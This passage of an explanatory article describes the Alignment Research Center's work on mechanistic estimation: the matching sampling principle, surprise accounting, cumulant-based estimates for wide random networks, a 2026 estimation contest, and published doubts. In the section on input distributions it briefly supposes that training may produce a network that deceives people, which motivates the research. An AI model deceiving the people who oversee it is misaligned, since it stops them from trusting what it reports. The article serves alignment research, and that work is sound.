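ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It remains a conjecture, and by itself it provides no method for finding the advice. In a version meant for trained networks, a second program monitors the training and generates the advice along the way, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

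### A hundred inputs that all return 1

Suppose a function takes n bits, and a simple calculation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation for these outputs should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 outputs it has seen and keeps its default of 0 for the others. For 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

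If the function always returns 1, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic answer is wrong by almost 1. The inequality allows no error here because the output has no variance. The estimator can pass only if the advice explains why the output is always 1, and ARC believes a short explanation exists whenever this happens.

Without that explanation, it is hard to defend ignoring the sample on grounds of accuracy. If the function returned 1 on fewer than 95% of inputs, 100 random inputs would all return 1 less than 0.6% of the time. ARC's reason for the rule is that sampling shows there is some cause without revealing what it is, and the cause may not apply to every input. If the function returns 0 on one input in a million, 100 random inputs will miss this 99.99% of the time. But an estimator that answers 0.0001 hasn't found the exception either. The rule is useful only if it leads someone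 to find the explanation.

### Counting surprise instead

ARC's 2024 update refers to surprise accounting, another way to judge explanations that ARC had already proposed. This method adds how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the fact still is given the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with probability 1/2ᵏ has k bits of surprise.

Suppose a circuit with four input bits returns 1 on all 16 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be 16 bits of surprise. Now suppose the circuit's last step returns 1 if either of two wires carries a 1. If the wires were like separate coin tosses, each output would be 1 with probability 3/4, and the surprise would fall to 6.6 bits. If one wire always carries the opposite of the other, the output has to be 1 and no surprise remains. But we also have to count how surprising the wiring is. If one random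 circuit in 16 were wired like this, the explanation would add 4 bits, for a total of 4 instead of 16.

This measure improves on the first version of the matching sampling principle, because an explanation that only lists the 16 outputs uses 16 bits and gains nothing. It can also give partial credit to an incomplete explanation. But someone has to decide how probable the outputs are, given the explanation, and how probable the wiring was. Those probabilities are what a heuristic estimator is supposed to provide. Comparing an estimate with sampling results doesn't require anyone to choose them.

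### Results for wide random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the main experiments, replaces a negative sum with zero. Wu and colleagues drew the weights at random and estimated the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

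Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and estimates the cumulants of each layer's outputs from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the outputs are from a normal distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider.

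For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is n times faster, taking time proportional to n/ε². The proof requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and assumes that each unit transforms its total with a polynomial. The experiments used the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, which isn't a polynomial.

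The experiments compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs, using five sets of random weights. They measured computation in arithmetic operations instead of running time. The table shows results for networks with 256 units per layer.

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
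| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once they track fourth-order cumulants |

A more evenly spread form of sampling, called quasi-Monte Carlo, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The experiments also covered rare events, for which squared error is a poor test. If an event has a probability of one in a million, the expected squared error of 1,000 samples is about 10⁻⁹, but always answering 0 has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². An estimator that ignores catastrophes can therefore beat sampling. Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, the error relative to the probability itself. They changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. For probabilities of around two in a million, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% with about as many operations as it would take to run 5,695 samples, which would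 usually include no such event.

ARC also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In practice the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because many of its small operations involve little arithmetic but take a lot of time, and ARC made no serious attempt to speed them up.

### Did the new goal lead to the result?

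The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that outperforming random sampling has been the better standard. The basic method, cumulant propagation, comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper. But ARC writes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it discovered the details that make the method accurate "only because we reoriented our research around outperforming random sampling".

One of those details concerns terms that involve the same unit more than once. In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is about 1/√n, or 1/16 for 256 units. The algorithm uses a series in powers of this number and can drop the later terms, since the fourth power is only 1/65,536. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, so its powers don't shrink. Dropping terms that repeat a unit therefore causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.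 Wu and colleagues fixed this by calculating the repeated terms separately. They also tracked one extra number when K is odd. When they removed both changes, the error stopped shrinking with width, as their analysis had predicted.

The experiment supports ARC's account without proving it, since it shows that the details matter but not that the researchers would have missed them under the old goal. Still, none of the six properties from 2022 limits the size of an error, so a researcher checking them would have had no particular reason to look for this flaw. Someone comparing the algorithm's squared error with that of sampling would notice the flaw as soon as they tried a wider network.

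On this evidence, the performance standard has worked better. Two years of work on coherence and unpredictable errors left open questions about what to require, whereas the sampling goal led within about a year to a theorem and a testable algorithm. But the presumption of independence and cumulant propagation both came from the earlier work, and requiring low error doesn't by itself suggest a method.

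### What happened when others joined in

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithm. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed number of operations, and the organizers ranked them mainly by squared error. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

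The first phase was hard for ARC's approach. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists the first-phase networks as 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L layers of width n. L/n is 1/64 for the four-layer networks in their paper but 1/8 for the first-phase networks, so each further order of cumulants helps much less.

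One team reported that it had spent most of its effort on analytic estimates, which it called "the wrong branch". It had misread a table and thought these estimates were beating sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes the team's final entry, which improved the sampling instead and did 2.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling for the same computation. Another contestant combined the two approaches, using analytic estimates to cancel part of the error in a calculation based on selected inputs. *Phase 1 post-mortem* reports that this halved the squared error in the last layer.

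These reports come from a small, unrepresentative group. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, cites one write-up whose author found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than the author's own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented.

The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which brings L/n back to 1/64. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that a one-person team using a version of cumulant propagation was around tenth place when it published its method. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

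Someone who cares only about squared error has no reason to prefer a purely analytic method to one combined with sampling. ARC has a reason to prefer the purely analytic method, but that reason depends on what "mechanistic" means.

### "Mechanistic" has no formal definition

Without the word "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be trivial. Random sampling would satisfy it without any advice, since its expected squared error is exactly what the inequality allows. But the word isn't fully defined, so neither is the principle. The summary of a talk on this research, *Low probability estimation*, describes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. It can't serve as one until "mechanistic" is defined.

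*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post giving one Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher's personal view, states ARC's working rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. For example, if two units rise and fall together in 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to conclude that they do so in general.

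In the post's example from number theory, each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to −20. Sampling divides −20 by 1,000, which gives −0.02. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the values are unrelated and half of them are +1, so its estimate for each unchecked number stays at 0. It divides −20 by 2³⁰, which gives about −0.00000002.

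If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic answer is far better. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the values up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin tosses, which supports the mechanistic answer. The rule also allows an estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

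The two cases show that the rule can help or hurt accuracy. It helps with prime factors because the default estimate is excellent. It hurts with the function that always returns 1 because the default is terrible, and a better estimate depends on somebody supplying the missing explanation. "Mechanistic" has no definition, though ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to use the word in their work. For the random networks, the lack of a definition hardly matters, because anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling.

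### Which problems does the average cover?

The theorem about random networks bounds the average error over normally distributed weights, and the matching sampling principle bounds an average over contexts. Guarantees like these hold unconditionally only on average over a stated distribution of problems, so they provide little assurance about a network that someone picked for a special reason.

ARC's algorithm tracks small departures from a normal distribution, but because training selects networks for their performance, a few high-order departures may matter most in a trained network. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because it covers the network before training, and hopes to find a way to update the estimator's advice after each training step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a different, more structured distribution. The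 choice of that distribution would then play much of the role of a Bayesian prior.

For trained networks, the principle's guarantee holds on average over the random choices made during training, provided that the program writing the advice works as intended. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check this advice. Suppose the training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program that observed the search can report the high average but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it.

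The distribution of real inputs can't be deduced from a network's weights. For example, the weights don't show how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice. The 2026 post allows the estimator to learn such facts from samples, since natural data hasn't been optimized to fool anyone, whereas training may have produced a network that deceives people. It adds that the estimator will probably need a prior over the possible input distributions. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width but an unknown center. Estimating the center from the samples and then averaging the function over the whole curve gives a lower error than averaging the function over the samples alone. ARC has spent little time on harder cases.

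### Published doubts

Some of the plainest criticism comes from inside ARC. The same post says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has published a series of posts on obstacles to the program, and ARC itself announced the series.

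One possible obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except the program's output on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, an efficient observer could learn no more from studying the finished network than from running it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by observing training, before any such scrambling is complete.

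It is also unclear how far the principle extends. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, given a record of how the parameters were chosen. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Even for random networks, they don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the networks are very deep or when the required error shrinks while the width stays fixed.
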